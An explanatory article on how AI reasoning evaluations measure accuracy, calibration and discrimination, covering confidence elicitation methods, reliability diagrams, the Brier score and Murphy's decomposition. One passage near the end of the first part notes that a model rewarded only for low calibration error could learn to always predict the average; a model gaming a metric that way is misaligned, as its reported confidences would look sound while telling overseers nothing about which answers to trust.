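# Measuring calibration versus accuracy in AI reasoning evaluations

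## Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Evaluations of AI reasoning usually report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Many also record a confidence for each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that is taken as the model's probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these confidences match the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other, so evaluators need to measure them separately. They also need to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

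### Definitions

Accuracy, calibration and discrimination are all computed from a table with one row per question, which holds the question, the model's answer, its confidence *p* and a correctness label *c* (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The confidence may be a percentage the model writes or a probability computed from its internal workings. The definitions are the same in both cases.

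A grader assigns the correctness label, and its errors carry over into every number computed from that label. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had to revise results for four language models because an automated scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The scorer missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. Correcting the labels raised one model's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

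Accuracy is the average of *c* over all questions. For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* between 0 and 1,

P(*c* = 1 | *p* = *v*) = *v*

In words, among all answers with confidence *v*, the probability of being right is *v*. This is a long-run property, so no finite test can establish it exactly. A model whose answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time will get 45 out of 50 right on average, but 43 or 47 would be unremarkable.

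A model is overconfident if its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident if it is below. Comparing the two averages is a cruder check than measuring calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that gave 0.3 confidence to its correct answers and 0.9 to its incorrect ones could have an average confidence equal to its accuracy and still be badly miscalibrated.

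Discrimination ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, illustrate it with a participant who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The discrimination is perfect, because a threshold between the two values sorts the answers without a mistake. The calibration is terrible, because the participant is 99% sure of answers that are always wrong. (Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and the term now turns up in papers on language models as well.)

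The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves a threshold down through the confidence values and plots, at each step, the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve has a simpler reading, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) credits to Hanley and McNeil's work of 1982. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

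AUROC = P(*p* of a right answer > *p* of a wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong answers, and 0.5 means no discrimination. AUROC is undefined unless there is at least one right and one wrong answer, because it is calculated from pairs of the two. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found an AUROC of 0.82 for seven language models on English multiple-choice questions, and 0.60 on translations of the same questions into African languages.

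### Four invented models

Four invented models make the differences concrete. Each answers 100 questions.

| Model | Confidence and results | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.6 on all 100 answers (60 right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 on all 100 answers (80 right) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
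| D | 1.0 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.6 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Model A's 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones make 2,400 right-wrong pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. In another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, the two confidences are equal, and each tie counts as half, which adds 375. Model A's AUROC is therefore 1,950 / 2,400, or 0.81. Model D has the same answers in the same two groups, so its AUROC is the same. As Grimbly notes, any strictly increasing change to the confidence numbers leaves AUROC unchanged. For Models B and C, every pair is a tie, so their AUROC is 0.5.

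Models A and B each answer 100 questions. A gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half 0.3 and gets 30% right. B gives every answer 0.6 and gets 60% right. Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but only A's confidence helps a reviewer decide which answers to check. A reviewer with time to check 50 answers could check A's low-confidence half and find 35 of its 40 errors. Because B's answers all have the same confidence, the reviewer would have to pick 50 at random and would find 20 errors on average.

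Cacioli describes two hypothetical models, of which the better-calibrated one is less useful. The first reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. The second reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and its average confidence is above its 80% accuracy. The first model scores better on calibration, although its confidence carries no information about any particular answer. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists constant confidence among the "degenerate" cases of calibration, as one way to cheat the measure.

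A similar contrast appears in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several sources of confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, using 842 questions for which all the sources were available. One source was a verbal label such as "fairly confident", converted to a number, and another was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The verbal confidence looked better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement. But it scored only about half as high on resolution, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The models were right on 28% of the questions, and their verbal confidence stayed near that figure for most answers, much as B's stays at 0.6.

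Model C is the most accurate of the four models, but it is overconfident by 0.15. Its confidence of 0.95 implies 5 errors in 100 answers, but it makes 20. Among the 15 real models that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested on 200 questions, the most accurate was also not the best calibrated.

C can still be a better choice than A. Suppose a person corrects every error they find when checking answers. With no checks, C leaves 20 errors and A leaves 40. Each check of A's low-confidence answers removes 0.7 errors on average, against 0.2 for a random check of C's answers, so A catches up at 40 checks and then moves ahead. At 50 checks, A leaves 5 errors and C leaves 10. The better choice therefore depends on how many answers users can check, as well as on the models' accuracy.

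### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. To draw one, an evaluator divides the range of confidence into intervals, computes the average confidence and the accuracy of the answers in each interval, and plots a point (or a bar) for each. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

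Model D has two points on the diagram. Its answers with confidence 1.0 have an accuracy of 0.9, so their point is 0.1 below the diagonal. Its answers with confidence 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.3, so their point is 0.3 below. D's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2, but the diagram shows that the gap is much larger for the less confident answers than for the more confident ones. It also shows that D's ordering is sound, since the point further to the right is also higher. Model A's two points and model B's single point lie on the diagonal, and model C's single point is 0.15 below it.

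The diagram has two weaknesses. First, as Guo and colleagues warn, it does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point based on three answers can look as reliable as one based on three thousand. They drew histograms of the confidence values above their own diagrams to show how the answers were distributed. Second, the diagram depends on the choice of intervals. With only two, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, both of D's groups would fall into the upper interval and merge into one point at confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.6. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, criticise such ad hoc choices because they make diagrams hard to reproduce, and propose an algorithm that derives the grouping from the data.

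*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) provides a real counterpart to D. A frontier model estimated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 0.62, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The model was overconfident by a wide margin in every band of the reliability diagram. For example, it solved two of the 42 problems it rated between 0.50 and 0.59. Its AUROC was still 0.71. It solved six of the 26 problems it rated 0.70 or higher and three of the 61 it rated lower. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate, but a mathematician deciding where to spend computing time would do better to follow the model's ranking than to ignore it, even though its probabilities are far too high to rely on.

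### General capability

Accuracy always refers to a particular set of questions. A model may score well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) because it is good at that subject, or because it is good at most things. Evaluators call the second of these "general capability", meaning performance shared across many benchmarks. It matters for calibration because a confidence measure that only rises and falls with general capability would add little information beyond ordinary benchmark scores.

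In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed a capabilities score for each of dozens of language models from its results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the single direction along which the models differed most (the first principal component). A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation on twelve more recent benchmarks, across 96 model configurations with a complete set of scores.

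Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index of the same kind, which combines 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. It argues for a single scale on the grounds that benchmarks tend to rank models alike. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Part of this agreement arises because models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks with long histories tend to correlate with each other.

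A single capability index also leaves out some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, acknowledges that models specialise, and cites an analysis with a second component for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark somewhat better than one index did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. General capability is a useful summary of what benchmarks have in common, but models may also differ in other traits. Measurements are needed to determine whether calibration or discrimination is one of them.

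### Origins in weather forecasting

Meteorologists worked on these problems long before computer scientists did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for probability forecasts now called the Brier score. The paper also compares 85 forecasts of rain with what happened. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions with a forecast below 20%, but on only half of those with a forecast of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones but gave probabilities that were too high, as D does, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. Brier added that judging whether forecasts are useful requires knowing how often they are near 0 or 1, as well as how closely they match observed frequencies.

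Three decades later, the statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Plotting observed frequency against forecast probability gives what Dawid calls the empirical calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a well-calibrated forecaster. Dawid also saw the problem that model B illustrates. A forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet the definition, so calibration can serve only as a minimum requirement.

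The idea reached a wide audience in machine learning through a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. They compared a small image classifier of a 1998 design with a much deeper one from 2016. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and the added confidence is not justified on new images. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. This finding applies to networks of that time. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image-recognition designs were both accurate and well calibrated.

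### Three questions for evaluators

Evaluators can measure accuracy and calibration separately in the invented models: A and D have the same accuracy, but A is perfectly calibrated and D is not. Published scores often mix the two, however, and Ren and colleagues found that whether "calibration" correlates with accuracy across models depends heavily on the metric.

Developers can improve calibration without changing accuracy. Replacing D's confidence scores of 1.0 with 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.3 turns D into A without changing any answers. Replacing C's 0.95 with 0.8 makes C calibrated too, but no renumbering can help identify C's errors, because C gives every answer the same score. Better discrimination has to come from somewhere else, possibly from training, which might reduce accuracy.

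Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by forecasting whatever scores best instead of what they believe. Calibration error is vulnerable to this when it becomes a target. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under commonly used measures, a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always predicts the average can get a lower calibration error than one who reports honest probabilities. A developer who rewarded a model only for low calibration error could therefore turn a model that gives informative probabilities into one that always predicts the average.

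## How a model's confidence is obtained

An evaluator can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes while generating text, ask the model to state it as a number, ask the model to judge its own answer, repeat the question and count matching answers, or train a separate classifier to predict errors. These methods can give very different values for the same answer.

One question can illustrate all the ways of obtaining a model's confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) in which year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model reasoned from rough biographical dates and answered 1961, but the correct answer is 1969.

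### Token and sequence probability

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to the answer it wrote. If "1961" consists of the tokens "19" and "61", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.45. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to 1.

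Calculating confidence from token probabilities requires no extra generation, but the evaluator needs access to those probabilities, which the makers of closed reasoning models generally do not provide. The result also depends on wording as well as content, since "1961" and "in 1961" each get only part of the probability that belongs to the same answer. Long responses get very low probabilities even when each token is likely, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004.

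In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested token-level confidence. In their first experiment, up to 20 open-weight models answered about 25,000 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the letter's probability served as the model's confidence. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, and with reasoning models.

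Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, which Müller and colleagues call polarisation. These models' confidence is nearly as uninformative as that of the invented model C, which gave every answer 0.95. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on questions that required several reasoning steps than on factual questions.

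### Why reasoning makes answer probability uninformative

The probability of a token depends on all the text before it. By the time the model writes its final answer to the Serra question, its reasoning already contains the conclusion that 1961 is the most plausible year. The probability of "1961" then measures how likely the model is to repeat that conclusion, and it can be close to 1 even if the conclusion is a guess.

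The point can be put as a formula. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning the model might generate:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose half of the model's possible lines of reasoning lead to the answer 1961 and half lead to other years, and that at the end of each one the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of 1961 is about 0.5, but an evaluator who reads the probability of the final tokens in any single response will record 0.99. That figure leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will generate.

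Models often reach their answer long before they write it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured this in five reasoning models by extracting a trial answer at each step. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that token probabilities were 3–20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it.

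A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect in a model that answers questions about images. The model answered, then reasoned further and answered again with all the earlier text still in its context. The probability of its answer rose from clearly below 1 to almost exactly 1, although the model had received no new evidence.

A higher answer probability may even be evidence of an error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including answer probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answer probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with reasoning on, a higher probability lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct. In the 32-billion-parameter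 model, the weight was negative in both modes. These weights measure what answer probability adds to the other five signals, so it might still be mildly useful alone.

Reasoning models also differ in how they distribute probability across answer options. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early, and their probabilities were polarised. Qwen3 and the models derived from DeepSeek-R1 discussed several options in their reasoning. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was largely at least as good as that of base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference but could not test this. The evidence for Magistral is weaker because it rarely finished reasoning within the limit, so the researchers had to cut it off and prompt it for an answer letter.

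The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen3, but they used models of different sizes and asked different questions. Müller and colleagues checked whether answer probabilities matched accuracy, while Althoubi checked what the probabilities added to other signals. An evaluator who wants to use answer probability should at least plot its distribution for the model being tested to see whether the values vary at all.

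### Stated confidence

The evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. For the Serra question, the model gave 75%. This method uses a few extra tokens and works with closed models, which is why Mei and colleagues chose it.

The weakness of this method is that a model generates "75" like any other text, and nothing ties the number to a calculation of how likely the answer is to be right. The number may reflect which figures usually follow such a request in the training data, or what kind of reply would satisfy the request. Müller and colleagues found that models used a small set of values, most of them high, and found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models did slightly better, and gpt-oss did best. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 or early 2025,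 which typically stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

One of Mei and colleagues' examples shows how much the wording of a request can affect a model's stated confidence. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a wrong answer to a chemistry question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a stated confidence of 95%. The researchers then showed the model the same reasoning and answer in a new session and asked for a new confidence rating. With a neutral request it gave 95%. When they told it to find flaws in the reasoning, it gave 75% if they mentioned that there had been an earlier confidence estimate and 80% if they did not.

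A model that has just been told to list flaws may give a lower number because that fits the task. The request may also suggest a particular number. For example, the sample prompt that Mei and colleagues print uses 80 to illustrate the reply format. These are single runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Rewording the original question had less effect. Average calibration hardly changed whether Mei and colleagues used a plain request or asked for step-by-step work, a confidence at each step, or five guesses.

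### P(True)

Another method asks the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Müller and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. The evaluator shows the model the Serra question with the proposed answer 1961, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the letter A, rescaled so that the probabilities of A and B sum to 1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

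P(True) avoids the problem of wording, because the number of ways to write 1961 does not affect it. It needs one more short query and access to token probabilities. But it relies on the probabilities of answer letters, so polarisation affects it too. In Müller and colleagues' second experiment, many models gave values close to 1 and few intermediate values, and the values were not meaningfully related to correctness.

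### Agreement among repeated samples

To measure agreement, an evaluator asks the Serra question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and extracts the year from each response. If six responses give 1961, three give 1969 and one gives 1968, the confidence in 1961 is 0.6. This method estimates the overall probability in the formula above, because each response follows its own line of reasoning. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same, and that is much harder for essays than for years.

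Müller and colleagues' second experiment compared four methods: agreement, stated confidence, P(True) and a refined sequence probability that ignores differences in wording. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models produced 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, ten for each prompt. The researchers applied every method to the same responses, so differences in the answers could not explain differences between the methods. Only agreement was well calibrated. The refined sequence probability was close to zero for every long response, whether right or wrong.

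The good calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to the choice of a final answer. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and measured agreement on those judgements. Rejecting a clearly wrong option is easier than choosing among four. Their arithmetic questions do not have this problem because they had free numerical answers.

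The main drawback is cost. The reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, so ten samples take about 42,000 tokens.

Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. If every line of reasoning about Serra starts from the same wrong biographical guess, all ten responses may give 1961. Althoubi found that reasoning makes matching errors more common. Across 1,171 problems with eight samples each, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller Qwen3 model. Agreement was still a strong signal there, with an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off.

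Results on hard multiple-choice questions are worse. Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that agreement did not track correctness in two small models on 198 GPQA questions. Guessing explains part of this. Althoubi calculates that a small Gemma model with 38.6% accuracy on four-option questions knew about 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, so 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. No signal from the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even an ideal confidence score would reach an AUROC of only 0.735, compared with the 0.605 that agreement reached.

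### Probes and other trained classifiers

A probe estimates confidence from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, rather than from its output as the previous methods do. The evaluator collects the activations for thousands of questions with known answers and trains a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given the activations from the Serra question, the classifier outputs a probability that 1961 is correct. This takes little compute for each new question, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

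*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, EACL 2026) presents a benchmark for such classifiers, with 347,496 responses from six open-weight reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. The researchers trained the classifiers on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on about 52,000 questions from six other datasets in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning, so the test also measured how well the classifiers transfer to new material. They left out agreement between repeated samples because generating the samples would have taken too much computation.

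The table gives results for selected methods, averaged over models and datasets. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so lower is better.

| Method | Input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own number | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Simple probe | Activations, one segment of reasoning at a time | 0.197 | 0.598 |
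| Token statistics | Token probabilities throughout the response | 0.178 | 0.639 |
| Sequence classifier | Activations from all segments | 0.165 | 0.653 |
| Graph network | Activations from all segments, linked in order | 0.154 | 0.659 |
| Text classifier | The written reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| Text classifier with segments | The written reasoning, divided into segments | 0.148 | 0.670 |

None of these methods discriminates well, since the best AUROC is only 0.672. The best classifiers used only the text of the reasoning, so activations offered no advantage over text in this test. More complex designs did not reliably beat simpler ones.

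Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that discrimination and calibration persistently trade off against each other. Their averages only weakly support this, because the text classifier with segments has the best ECE and is within 0.002 of the best AUROC. The comparison also puts stated confidence at a disadvantage on ECE, because the classifiers learned how high their scores should be from 10,000 labelled examples and the models had none.

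A trained classifier may pick up on something other than correctness. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's responses to mathematics problems and got an AUROC of 0.81. Adjusting for response length lowered this to 0.47, about chance level. The count of hedging words had reflected length, and long responses tend to go with hard problems. Classifiers can also fail on models they weren't fitted to. Althoubi's six-signal classifier fitted to Gemma models had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo models, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo.

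### Confidence before reasoning, after reasoning and on review

An evaluator also has to choose when to ask for the model's confidence. Before reasoning, the model can estimate the chance that it will answer the question correctly, P(correct | question). After reasoning, it can estimate the chance that the answer it gave is correct, P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). Suppose a model gets the Serra question right in four attempts out of ten. Its ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.4 on every attempt. After reasoning, it is higher for an attempt that recalls a specific document and lower for one that guesses from birth dates.

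*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state one confidence number before reasoning and another after answering. During training, a model made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. The target for the first number was the share of the 32 attempts that were correct, and the target for the second was 1 if the attempt it followed was correct and 0 if not. Each number *p* earned a reward of 1 − (*p* − target)², and the model earned a separate reward for correct answers.

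The researchers compared the confidence number CALIBER gives after the answer with simplified versions of earlier methods, which train a single number. On 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER, against 0.059 with the best of the earlier methods. For the larger model the figures were almost equal, at 0.022 and 0.023, but the earlier method gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, and its AUROC was only 0.51, against 0.80 for CALIBER. The mathematics figures may be slightly too favorable, since the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. They did not use the TriviaQA trivia questions to make that choice, and there CALIBER's ECE was 0.082 against 0.121 for the smaller model and 0.111 against 0.119 for the larger one.

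On TriviaQA, the larger model's average confidence before reasoning was 0.90 for questions it went on to answer correctly and 0.89 for those it got wrong. After it answered, the averages were 0.80 and 0.53. Almost all of its ability to tell right from wrong answers came from seeing its own reasoning and answer. Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped, which raised the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.111 to 0.256 but made little difference for the smaller model on mathematics.

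Without such training, more reasoning can make a model more confident in its wrong answers. Mei and colleagues looked at questions that o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort. Because all these answers were wrong, their ECE equals the average confidence. It rose by about 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the lowest level of effort to the highest.

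They therefore tried a second pass, which they call introspective uncertainty quantification. In a new session, the model reads the reasoning from the first session and rates the answer, but cannot change it. The researchers used the same three requests as in the chemistry example. For the Serra question, the model noted in its review that the reasoning rested on inexact biographical guesses, and its confidence fell from 75% to 20%.

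Averaged over three models and three hard question sets, the neutral request slightly worsened ECE, while the requests to find flaws improved it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated, became less well calibrated, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

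The improvement does not prove that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 found their errors. Both were overconfident, so lowering all their ratings by a similar amount would also have reduced their ECE. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC or another measure of discrimination, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Naming the method with the score

CALIBER's larger model shows how much a calibration score depends on how confidence is obtained. On TriviaQA, it answered 57% of questions correctly, and its confidence after answering had an ECE of 0.111. For the same answers, its confidence before reasoning averaged about 0.89, or 0.32 above its accuracy. The ECE of that earlier confidence must be at least 0.32, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

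A calibration score depends on both the model and the method used to elicit its confidence, so researchers must report both with the score. For stated confidence, the method includes the wording of the request and whether it comes before or after the reasoning. For agreement between samples, it includes the number of samples and the randomness setting. For a probe, it includes the questions and the model used to produce the training data. Without these details, a reader cannot compare two models' scores, because even the ranking of models can change with the method.

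## The Brier score and expected calibration error

The two most common ways to combine confidences and correctness labels into a score are the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome. It rewards honest probabilities, but it also depends on accuracy and discrimination. ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. It measures only calibration, so a model can get an almost perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence is close to its overall accuracy.

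### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. For *n* answers with confidence *p* and correctness *c*, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *c*)²

Two lines of algebra show that it is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes that an answer has probability *π* of being right and reports *p*, the expected penalty is

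*π*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *π*)*p*²

= (*p* − *π*)² + *π*(1 − *π*)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *π*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can do best by exaggerating. For a forecaster with a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

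The other widely used proper rule is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which gives a penalty of −log *p* for a right answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. These penalties have no upper limit, while the Brier score's penalty for an answer is never more than 1. The invented model D gave a confidence of 1.0 to five wrong answers, so its log loss is infinite. This is a practical problem for stated confidence, because language models often give a confidence of 100%. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. An evaluator using log loss on such data has to cap the confidences first, and the result then depends on the cap.

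### Murphy's decomposition

From best to worst, the Brier score ranks the four invented models A (0.15), C (0.1825), D (0.20) and B (0.24). C beats D even though C is overconfident and gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, while D's confidence puts the answers in a useful order. To see why, we have to split the score into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973. The derivation below follows *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026).

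Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group *k* contains a share *w*ₖ of the answers, with confidence *p*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ. The algebra of the previous section, with *a*ₖ in place of *π*, gives the average penalty in the group as (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)

The quantity *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ) is the variance of the outcomes within group *k*. By the law of total variance, the variance of all outcomes together, *a*(1 − *a*) for an overall accuracy of *a*, equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' accuracies. Substituting this into the second sum gives Murphy's result:

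Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is confusingly named, because it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
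|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

D's confidence is 0.1 too high on half its answers and 0.3 too high on the other half, so its reliability term is ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.05. The two halves have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the overall accuracy of 0.6, which gives a resolution of 0.09.

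C's lack of resolution raises its Brier score by 0.09 relative to D's. Its other two terms more than offset this: its uncertainty term is 0.08 lower because C is more accurate, and its reliability term is 0.0275 lower. A single Brier score therefore mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models of different accuracy. The score also does not consistently improve with accuracy. A model that got 20% of its answers right would have the same uncertainty term as C, which gets 80% right, because the term is low whenever nearly all the outcomes are the same.

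The uncertainty term is also a benchmark, because it equals the Brier score of a forecaster who reports the overall average every time (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*). Confidences improve on that constant forecast only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term. A and D pass this test, but C fails because reporting 0.8 for every answer would lower its Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16.

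Errors in a single category can make a forecaster score worse than a constant forecast. In an artificial example from Siegert, the true probability of an event takes six values from 0.05 to 0.55, all equally common. The forecaster reports the first five correctly but forecasts 1 when the true probability is 0.55. The reliability term is 0.034 and the resolution term is 0.029, so these forecasts score slightly worse than a constant forecast of 0.3, although five out of six are exactly right.

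Comparing Brier scores before and after correcting the confidences gives the same three terms. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses this method and calls the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Correcting D's confidences turns it into A and lowers its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15, so D's miscalibration is 0.05. The corrected score is 0.09 lower than the 0.24 of a constant forecast, so D's discrimination is 0.09. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition from the Brier score to strictly proper scores in general.

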